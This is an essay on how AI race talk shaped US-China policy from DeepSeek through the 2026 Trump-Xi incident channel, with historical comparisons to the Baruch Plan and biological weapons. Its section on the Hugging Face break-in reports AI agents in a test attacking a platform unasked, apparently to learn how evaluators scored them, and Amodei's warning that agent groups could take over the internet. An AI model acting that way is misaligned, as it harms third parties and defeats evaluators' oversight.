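*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) examines how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. It compares US government documents, articles from Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. It looks at how each group connected a physical thing to a political story, with chips linked to sovereignty, data centres to scale, and model weights to openness.

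Chips are the clearest example because all four groups were discussing the same hardware. The H800 was a processor that Nvidia had slowed down to sell legally in China.

- In US government texts, the chip was a chokepoint that leaked. The House Select Committee accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted ones were reaching China through Singapore.
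- Xinhuanet's writers treated the same chip as evidence of a blockade that had failed. American controls were meant to strangle Chinese industry, they argued, but had only forced Chinese companies to innovate.
- On Reddit, people connected the chip mainly with Nvidia's share price.
- Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

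Posts on Reddit and Zhihu suggest that neither the American nor the Chinese public simply repeated its government's account of DeepSeek, although people who post there are not a representative sample of either country. Similarly, polls after Sputnik found that ordinary Americans were calmer than Congress.

Liu and Widder argue more broadly that talk of a race helps create the race. Officials and companies use such talk to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of a race and as a reason for more. With chips, the United States restricts sales because it sees itself in a race. Nvidia designs a weaker chip that complies, and a Chinese company does well with it. American officials then treat that success as a sign that the restrictions have gaps and need tightening, while Chinese officials treat it as a reason to rely on their own industry. Liu and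 Widder describe a similar cycle for data centres. Investors pay for them because they believe that more computing power brings more capable AI, and the finished buildings then seem to confirm the belief.

This helps to explain why American officials responded to R1 in 2025 by calling for more hardware, even though R1 seemed to show that good AI needed less than people had thought. A less suspicious explanation is that they expected efficiency to increase the total demand for chips, as Atalan and Lehane did, because people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Economists call this Jevons' paradox. Someone who believed it could favour more data centres after R1 without caring about China.

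The evidence supports the cycle less well than it supports the four readings. Texts written after an event show how people justified their policies, but not whether they would have adopted other policies if they had talked differently. Most of the acceleration in Washington came before DeepSeek, so events fit poorly with a short version of the cycle, in which DeepSeek caused alarm and the alarm caused acceleration. They fit a longer version better. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the chip controls of 2022 followed years of such talk. Liu and Widder also go a little too far when they deny that the race is a fact. R1 performed about as well as o1 regardless of what anyone called it, and customs officers could check whether banned chips are passing through Singapore.

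### How the plan sounded in Shanghai

The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai three days after the White House published the Action Plan. Samm Sacks, who attended, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting brought up the plan's first line. The participant said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

A Chinese official who proposes slower releases or stricter testing has to answer colleagues who worry about falling behind, and Washington had just announced that it meant to dominate. In terms of the game described earlier, the plan raised China's estimate of the chance that the United States would race.

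Still, this is one unnamed person's remark, reported second-hand in an article critical of talk of an AI race. Other events at the same conference suggest that safety advocates could still speak publicly. *World AI Conference Recap*, by aisafetychina, lists the conference's first plenary session devoted to AI safety, at which the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo in April, warned that humans could lose control of AI that improves itself. Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement calling for red lines. The plan may still have weakened safety advocates in private arguments with officials, which outsiders could not observe.

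### Kimi K3 and the next "DeepSeek moment"

After January 2025, "DeepSeek moment" became a stock phrase. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, set off a debate about whether another had arrived (The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025)). But DeepSeek's own V4, in April 2026, caused less of a shock than its predecessor, according to Gordon's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026).

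Commentators revived the Sputnik comparison after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model beat the best public American models in one set of coding tests and cost $15 per million output tokens (the units of text that a model produces), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. In April, the US government's AI testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that lead gone. The data company GlobalData, which tracks social media, found several prominent commentators using the phrase "AI Sputnik moment" (Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026)). An employee promoting the company at Moonshot's stand in Shanghai told Samm Sacks, "This is the next DeepSeek moment!" (DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines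 World AI Conference*).

Investors were calmer than in 2025. Nvidia's shares were down 1.2% on the afternoon after the release, compared with 17% on the day of the DeepSeek crash. Politicians and commentators reacted much as before. David Sacks said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation, while the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). A White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and trained K3 on the outputs of American models (Stan (2026), in *White House*). Moonshot denied training on American models, and Nvidia's chief executive disputed the official's account. American officials were again treating a Chinese success as a leak, as Liu and Widder would expect. But the chip controls also had effects that did not depend on anyone's interpretation. In June the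 Chinese company Meituan had released a large model that it said it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

The alarm over K3 in 2026 put more at risk than the alarm over R1 had. There was little regulation left to give up when R1 arrived, but by the time of K3, Washington was seriously discussing safety rules for the most powerful models. Axios wrote that tougher rules could slow American companies just as China sped up, while looser ones could allow the release of dangerous capabilities. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) warned that banning Chinese models would undo "delicate and necessary progress" in talks with Beijing on AI safety.

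Xi Jinping addressed the Shanghai conference the day after the release. He promised that China would keep supporting open models and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security in the field of AI". A securitization theorist might say much the same, but the position also suited a country whose companies wanted American chips and foreign customers. The Chinese and American governments stayed in contact despite the alarm over K3. Xi visited Washington in September, and in November Liu and Widder wrote that he and Trump were about to meet again in Shenzhen and that they expected the two leaders to continue their dialogue on AI there.

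## Did the warnings about dangerous AI in 2026 lead governments to race or to talk?

Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Americans mainly because a rival had built them. The alarms of 2026 are a more direct test of whether warnings of danger speed up competition, because American companies were reporting trouble with their own systems. Governments responded by both competing and talking. By late November the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, but had also agreed with China to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents.

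### The model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

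The news signaled both danger and capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that the most advanced models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He added that Mythos proved AI models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He was arguing that earlier proposals, such as transparency laws, did not go far enough, but a general could read the same words as a reason to acquire such a model.

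Anthropic took the first exceptional measure itself by limiting access to its model to a short list of trusted organisations. A defence ministry might restrict a dangerous technology in the same way, but a minister would have to persuade somebody first, while a company can decide whom it serves. Securitization theory fits this case badly because it assumes a speaker who needs an audience's consent. The restriction delayed the release of such models but did not stop their development. On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

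Washington and Beijing agreed to talk soon after the Mythos announcement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they decided at a summit in Beijing in May to launch a new round of discussions on AI safety. Former American officials defended the plan by arguing that talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a competitive reason to talk, and it would appeal even to an official who thought AI was perfectly safe. Mythos may have helped to revive the talks, but the idea was older. President Biden's officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

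The European Union already had a law for dangerous models, the AI Act. It requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This is risk framing, since the duties are permanent and are not directed at an adversary. But they apply to models that companies put on the European market, so it is unclear how they apply to a model that its developer withholds from almost everyone.

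It is hard to tell whether Mythos made Chinese companies hurry. Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months later, but it had probably begun work on the model before anyone outside Anthropic knew what Mythos could do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

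This was closer to a pure danger signal than Mythos had been. A government might well want agents that are good at breaking into computers, but it would not want them to choose their own targets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored the test. A rival government could learn more from this about what can go wrong with large groups of agents than about how to build a better weapon.

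California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit is an ordinary way for a government to respond to a danger. The state has to prove its claims under existing law, and OpenAI can answer them in public. If California wins, carelessness will cost AI companies more, which should slow them a little. But Californian courts have little hold over developers in China, so a politician worried about Kimi K3 could object that the suit slows only one side.

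*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that US federal officials, in talks with China before the September summit, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The officials used national security to justify telling a rival about accidents, whereas securitization theorists usually expect such talk to lead to secrecy.

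### Amodei's case for slowing down and staying ahead

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a group of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could cause catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

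Amodei saw little sense in the slowdown that others proposed in 2023. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anybody in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. By 2026 the models were worth studying, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies would keep training models but spend longer making them safe, and outsiders would check that they had.

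His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

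Most of this is risk framing, because Amodei described conditions that could lead to harm and proposed precautions that companies would have to keep up for years. But he also named China as a rival and called for holding it back. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei wanted the American government to deny China "powerful AI chips" and the machines for making them, to act against smugglers, and to stop Chinese companies from using chips in foreign data centres over the internet.

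Amodei had defended this combination before. In an interview after DeepSeek's rise, Schneider asked him how he had come to support export controls after warning about races, and he replied that "the two things aren't really opposed". He worried about a race in which the United States and China were equally matched. The argument seems to be that China's companies cannot keep up without many advanced chips, so withholding them gives the United States a lead, and a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety. If the two countries were level, each would fear that any delay would put it behind. In line with this argument, he promised in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

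The race models discussed earlier only partly support this argument, since some laggards in them take greater risks to catch up. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) pressed Amodei on what a lead would achieve. Bauschard agreed that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he asked how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. The question about control is harder for Amodei to answer. If the main danger is that developers lose control of their systems, being first to build one protects nobody unless the leader has used its extra time to learn how to control it. By Amodei's own reasoning, then, the export controls make the world safer only if American companies do slow down.

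Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should be trusted to police itself. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that give their models away, so it would benefit if they had fewer chips. But a general slowdown would hurt a company in the lead, and outside evaluators can embarrass the company that admits them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. By 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) was assessing new commitments from several company leaders.

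Anthropic has also argued for a lead in less cautious terms. In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, it urged policymakers to tighten controls on Chinese laboratories' access to computing power, stop those laboratories from copying the abilities of American models, and speed up adoption of AI in democracies. It warned that the chance to "lock in" an American lead would not last long. A Chinese official who had read the paper would have had some reason to suspect that the September essay was a plan for winning.

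### How Beijing replied

On 14 September the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, carried the commerce ministry's reply, along with quotes from three Chinese researchers. The ministry said Amodei had supplied more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". As Stan observes, the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal post as if it were White House policy.

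Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. He said Amodei accepted that pacing AI would eventually require cooperation with China, yet wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly sought to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed to Anthropic's competition with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at the Shenzhen Institute, focused more on the language, arguing that saying AI will decide both a country's security and civilisation's fate turns the companies that make it from ordinary businesses into "strategic infrastructure".

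Xiang's account of the plan is accurate except for its adjectives. Amodei openly wants both cooperation and a wider lead. Liu's remark comes close to securitization theory and would apply equally well to Amodei's June claim that models like Mythos have strategic consequence. If an American company is strategic infrastructure, its safety proposals begin to look like moves by the American state.

The quoted objections were to the chip restrictions, the American lead and Anthropic's motives. None of the three researchers is quoted as denying that AI might escape human control or saying that companies should go faster. The race signal therefore seems to have come more from the demand for export controls than from the warning about dangerous agents. This is not conclusive, because a commerce ministry deals with trade restrictions and could be expected to focus on them. A science ministry might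 have replied to other parts of the essay.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, took the Chinese objection seriously without giving up the controls. He argued in October that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of restricting China's AI development to obtain a deal that binds both countries. Amodei, by contrast, wants the United States to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls", so China would face the same restrictions whether it cooperated or not. If Washington were willing to relax the controls in return for a verified slowdown, Chinese officials would have something to gain from accepting one, though they would also have to believe that Washington would keep its promise.

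### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The commerce ministry's anger did not stop the talks. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York to discuss trade, critical minerals and AI, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Four days later, the ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations. This was ten days after the Global Times had carried its attack on Amodei. The ministry's spokesperson called the wider discussions candid and constructive, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Jiao and Wang (2026) report for China National Radio that Bessent and He led the AI dialogue themselves.

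Bessent's part in the talks is surprising because he had at first dismissed the idea of shared standards with China. It also means that officials from economic ministries were in charge. If the summer's danger signals had securitized AI in the way critics fear, defence or intelligence officials would probably have led the response.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The American account is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese account is in *Urgent* (2026), a short notice from the state news agency Xinhua.

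| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Arrangement for incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's current preferred term for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". The two accounts of the meeting otherwise match closely, which has some significance because these governments often publish quite different accounts of the same meeting.

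Both texts are also very short. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

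These gaps matter because reporting an incident can reveal a capability. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and the government used the channel to warn Beijing. Chinese officials would learn that their own networks might be at risk, but also that an American laboratory had agents capable of escaping. Each government therefore has a reason to define "incident" narrowly. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, since American agents attacked a private platform and did little damage. The channel also may not cover dangerous discoveries, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

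Both governments also took care to limit what the agreement meant. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to China's foreign ministry that the deal reflected the American preference for narrow safety arrangements rather than the broad multilateral rules China had long favoured. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. He did not say whether China had changed its position. The exchange appears in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik.

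Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone," according to Berkowitz. The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building missiles for decades. A hotline makes it less likely that one side will mistake an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. The AI channel could likewise work as intended while both countries developed AI as fast as they could.

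### The November meeting

Bessent described larger ambitions for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share testing methods and have a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sharing methods is a smaller step than adopting a shared standard, so his change of mind may have been smaller than it looks. Trump had been less enthusiastic in September. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

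On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Three days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

The main result on AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His descriptions of the agreement vary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could include choosing a single target, but then of "major military actions" and launching a "major military operation", which would exclude many smaller decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans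 in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, Guangming Online, 2026), does not mention a military pledge. According to the account, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Biden and Xi had set a precedent for such a pledge in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge that Bessent described covers more kinds of force but is much vaguer.

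The leaders discussed AI, so the exchange due in November took place at least in that sense. Neither Bessent's remarks to CNBC nor Xinhua's account describes a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua calls "strategic stability", which might include AI.

Bessent insisted that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. This is the clearest example from 2026 of a senior official turning a warning of danger into a reason to race. He was worried about hacking, the same ability that had led Anthropic to restrict access to its own model, Mythos.

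American policy in November looked much like the China part of Amodei's plan. Washington was talking to Beijing about safety while tightening chip controls, and it had acted on remote access to data centres, as he had asked. But his essay may have had little influence on this policy. The United States had been tightening chip controls since 2022, and officials had a more immediate reason to look strict because Nvidia's chief executive had recently resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

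The measures that would slow American companies had made less progress. Amodei welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. OpenAI announced in mid-November that METR and three other organisations would assess its work from inside the company. But in his November essay Amodei was still only outlining a law that would include mandatory testing and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. It is easier for an American government to restrict China than its own most valuable companies, so a plan that depends on doing both can turn into a plan for staying ahead, even if its author sincerely wanted to slow down.

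### Danger, trade or both?

The AI agreement was arguably mostly a by-product of trade bargaining. The finance officials who negotiated it were also dealing with tariffs and rare-earth minerals, and a trade truce was due to expire on 10 November. The summit extended the truce and made progress on a plan to cut tariffs, and the Chinese government described the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations. Presidents who meet four times in a year need something to announce each time, and an agreement to exchange views is easy to reach because it commits neither side to slow down.

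*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought both governments might start with relatively easy subjects, such as farm trade, rather than AI and chip controls, to show results and build trust. This is weak evidence against the idea that the leaders picked AI because it was convenient. But an incident channel with no definitions is much easier to agree on than rules for selling chips.

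Trade alone doesn't explain why the leaders chose a channel for incidents. The truce Trump and Xi reached in South Korea a year earlier covered tariffs and minerals but created no such channel. Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face followed, and American officials then proposed an alert system for such events. These warnings probably led the negotiators to this particular idea, though AI had also become more important to both economies during the year and might have reached the agenda anyway.

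The order of events also limits what each warning could have contributed. The governments agreed in May to hold AI talks, so only Mythos could have influenced that decision. Bessent said of his September meeting with He that they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). Amodei's essay appeared only eight days before that meeting, so it can hardly have started the dialogue. The July incident came at a time when it could have turned a general plan to talk into a specific proposal for alerts.

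Trump and Xi most likely met because of trade and used the occasion to reach an agreement about the dangers of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up because they could stop disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests that they wanted protection against accidents and misunderstandings in general.

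If AI safety is part of the trade talks, either government can suspend discussion of it during a quarrel about tariffs or chips. The current truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapses and officials in both capitals still warn each other of AI incidents, those warnings will be much better evidence that they fear a shared danger than anything the two presidents have said so far.

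## Why do great powers often treat a danger to everyone as a contest?

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. In his doctoral dissertation, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears examined the broader problem of why states so seldom take extraordinary action against dangers that could destroy all of them. He called this pattern macrosecuritization failure.

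By his definition, such a failure occurs when somebody with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states then do too little to reduce or remove the danger. This test is stricter than the Copenhagen School's, because a government can accept a warning completely and still do too little.

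Sears thought that the outcome depends on the great powers, since no world government can act for humanity. He counted as great powers only the states able to threaten everyone's survival, and found three of them: the United States, Russia and China, as Belfield (2023) recalls in the tribute *Nathan Sears*. In each of these countries two accounts of a danger compete. One says that humanity must survive and recommends mutual restraint. The other says that the nation must survive and recommends strength. If the national account wins, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. Sears named three things that influence which account wins:

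- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how much influence the people promoting each account have at home, and what they stand to gain
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat

Great powers often treat a shared danger as a contest partly because nations have armies, budgets and ministries whose staff plan for war with a rival, while humanity has none of these. A state that holds back also bears the burden immediately and alone, but shares the benefit with everyone, including its rival. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that putting the nation first is self-defeating with nuclear weapons, because national security is supposed to ensure survival and a nuclear catastrophe would destroy the nation too.

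That argument is stronger over a century than over a president's term. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of a war is about 4% over four years and about 63% over a hundred. Each leader may therefore reasonably expect to leave office before one happens. Rendall (2026), summarising his article *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, points to surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a worry for the distant future or as something they could do nothing about.

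### Ten attempts to protect humanity

Sears examined ten attempts to get states to act on humanity's behalf. He studied three in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward.

| Danger | Judgement | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy without international control | Failure | The US and the Soviet Union built rival arsenals |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | At least partial success | Most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
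| Biological weapons | At least partial success | A 1972 convention banned them |
| Ozone hole | At least partial success | The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals responsible |
| Nuclear winter | At least partial success | The superpowers began large cuts in their arsenals in the late 1980s |
| Global warming | Failure | Governments signed a convention in 1992, but emissions kept rising |
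| Existence of nuclear weapons | Failure | No nuclear-armed state joined the 2017 treaty banning them |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | No agreement limits how powerful AI may become |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Many parliaments declared an emergency, but global emissions stayed high |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Governments fully met none of the 20 targets they had set for 2020 |

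Several of these judgements are debatable. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests. Mikhail Gorbachev took it seriously, but he also had economic reasons to want fewer missiles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, yet nine states now have them. The judgement on AI is the most provisional, because Sears finished his dissertation before the extinction statement of 2023 and long before the American and Chinese governments began their dialogue.

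### The Baruch Plan

Scientists tried hardest to prevent a contest over atomic energy. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the wartime allies could agree on how to control it. The two leaders refused, and asked officials to make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

After Hiroshima, the idea of international control quickly entered official policy. Hatz reports that *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951, found that the bomb's spectacular impact and the sense of crisis led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive or extreme. The alarm therefore made radical cooperation easier to discuss at first, which is not what we would expect if emergencies lead to races.

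The most original proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written for the State Department by a small group that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The group first considered letting each country run its own atomic industry under international inspection, but decided this would not work because it would need a vast number of inspectors, who would quarrel constantly with their hosts. The scientists best able to do the job would also not want to spend their lives policing others. The report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. A country that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, which everyone would notice.

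President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the United Nations with a plan based on the report. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". This was a clear macrosecuritizing move, because he made the whole world the referent object and asked states to hand over part of their sovereignty. But he had added provisions that the UN would punish violators and that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would also keep its bombs until the system of control was working.

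Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. Each order put one side at risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans were still armed. If the Americans then changed their minds, Moscow would have given away its secrets and still have no bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would disarm first and have to trust a closed country not to build bombs in secret. On 1 July the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll with Soviet observers present, which is unlikely to have reassured them.

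The UN's atomic energy commission approved a version of the plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Sears's explanation fits much of this. The American monopoly was new and everyone knew it would be temporary, so the distribution of power was unstable. As for the leaders' beliefs, Rendall describes Truman as only half persuaded of the need for international control and thinks Stalin never considered it. The scientists had access to officials but no control over the negotiations, which Truman assigned to a man who distrusted the Soviet Union.

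There is much less evidence that the warnings caused the race. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, in response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States did not speed up right after the speech. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and only thirteen a year later, and its largest increases came after the Berlin blockade, the Soviet test and the outbreak of war in Korea.

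American secrecy contributed to an ally's decision to build its own bomb. In August 1946 Congress passed an act that put atomic energy under a civilian commission but barred it from sharing information about weapons, even with Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs. Five months later the British government secretly decided to make its own. It had other motives, including prestige, but the act had removed the main alternative.

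Hatz reports that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux, for example, argues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The Soviets objected to the Baruch Plan on these grounds, and Chinese commentators said much the same about Amodei's essay in 2026.

An AI version of the Atomic Development Authority would also need something as easy to control as uranium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that several writers have proposed such a monopoly on advanced AI research. Advanced chips might work for now, but the paper predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. It is more optimistic about joint safety research, which could succeed even if every plan for control failed.

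### Biological weapons

The same two superpowers behaved differently over biological weapons. In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty to ban them separately from chemical weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, and would keep only defensive research. He said mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The Soviet Union had wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate treaty, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

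The United States and the Soviet Union were still bitter rivals with thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at each other, but the value of the biological weapons they were giving up was different. Nixon's advisers told him that these weapons were slow and unreliable, and that wind or infected travellers could carry a disease back to the attacker. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use them if anybody used germs against America. Biological weapons were also cheap, so a ban would help keep poorer countries from acquiring a weapon of mass destruction.

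The balance of influence in Washington was different too. The secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked for the review that led to Nixon's decision. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had known Henry Kissinger at Harvard, made the scientific case against the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, but the programme was small and had few defenders in Congress.

Nixon therefore spoke for humanity in public while reasoning mainly about American interests. In the game described earlier, holding back is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if each racer adds enough danger to outweigh the prize. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 100. If the gain from leading and the loss from being left behind are both 1, each racer needs to add only a little more than one percentage point of danger, a situation that resembles biological weapons in 1969. If the gain and the loss are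 both 12, each must add more than twelve percentage points, which resembles atomic weapons in 1946.

Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated. It then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. The treaty had no inspection system, which had made it easy to sign. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

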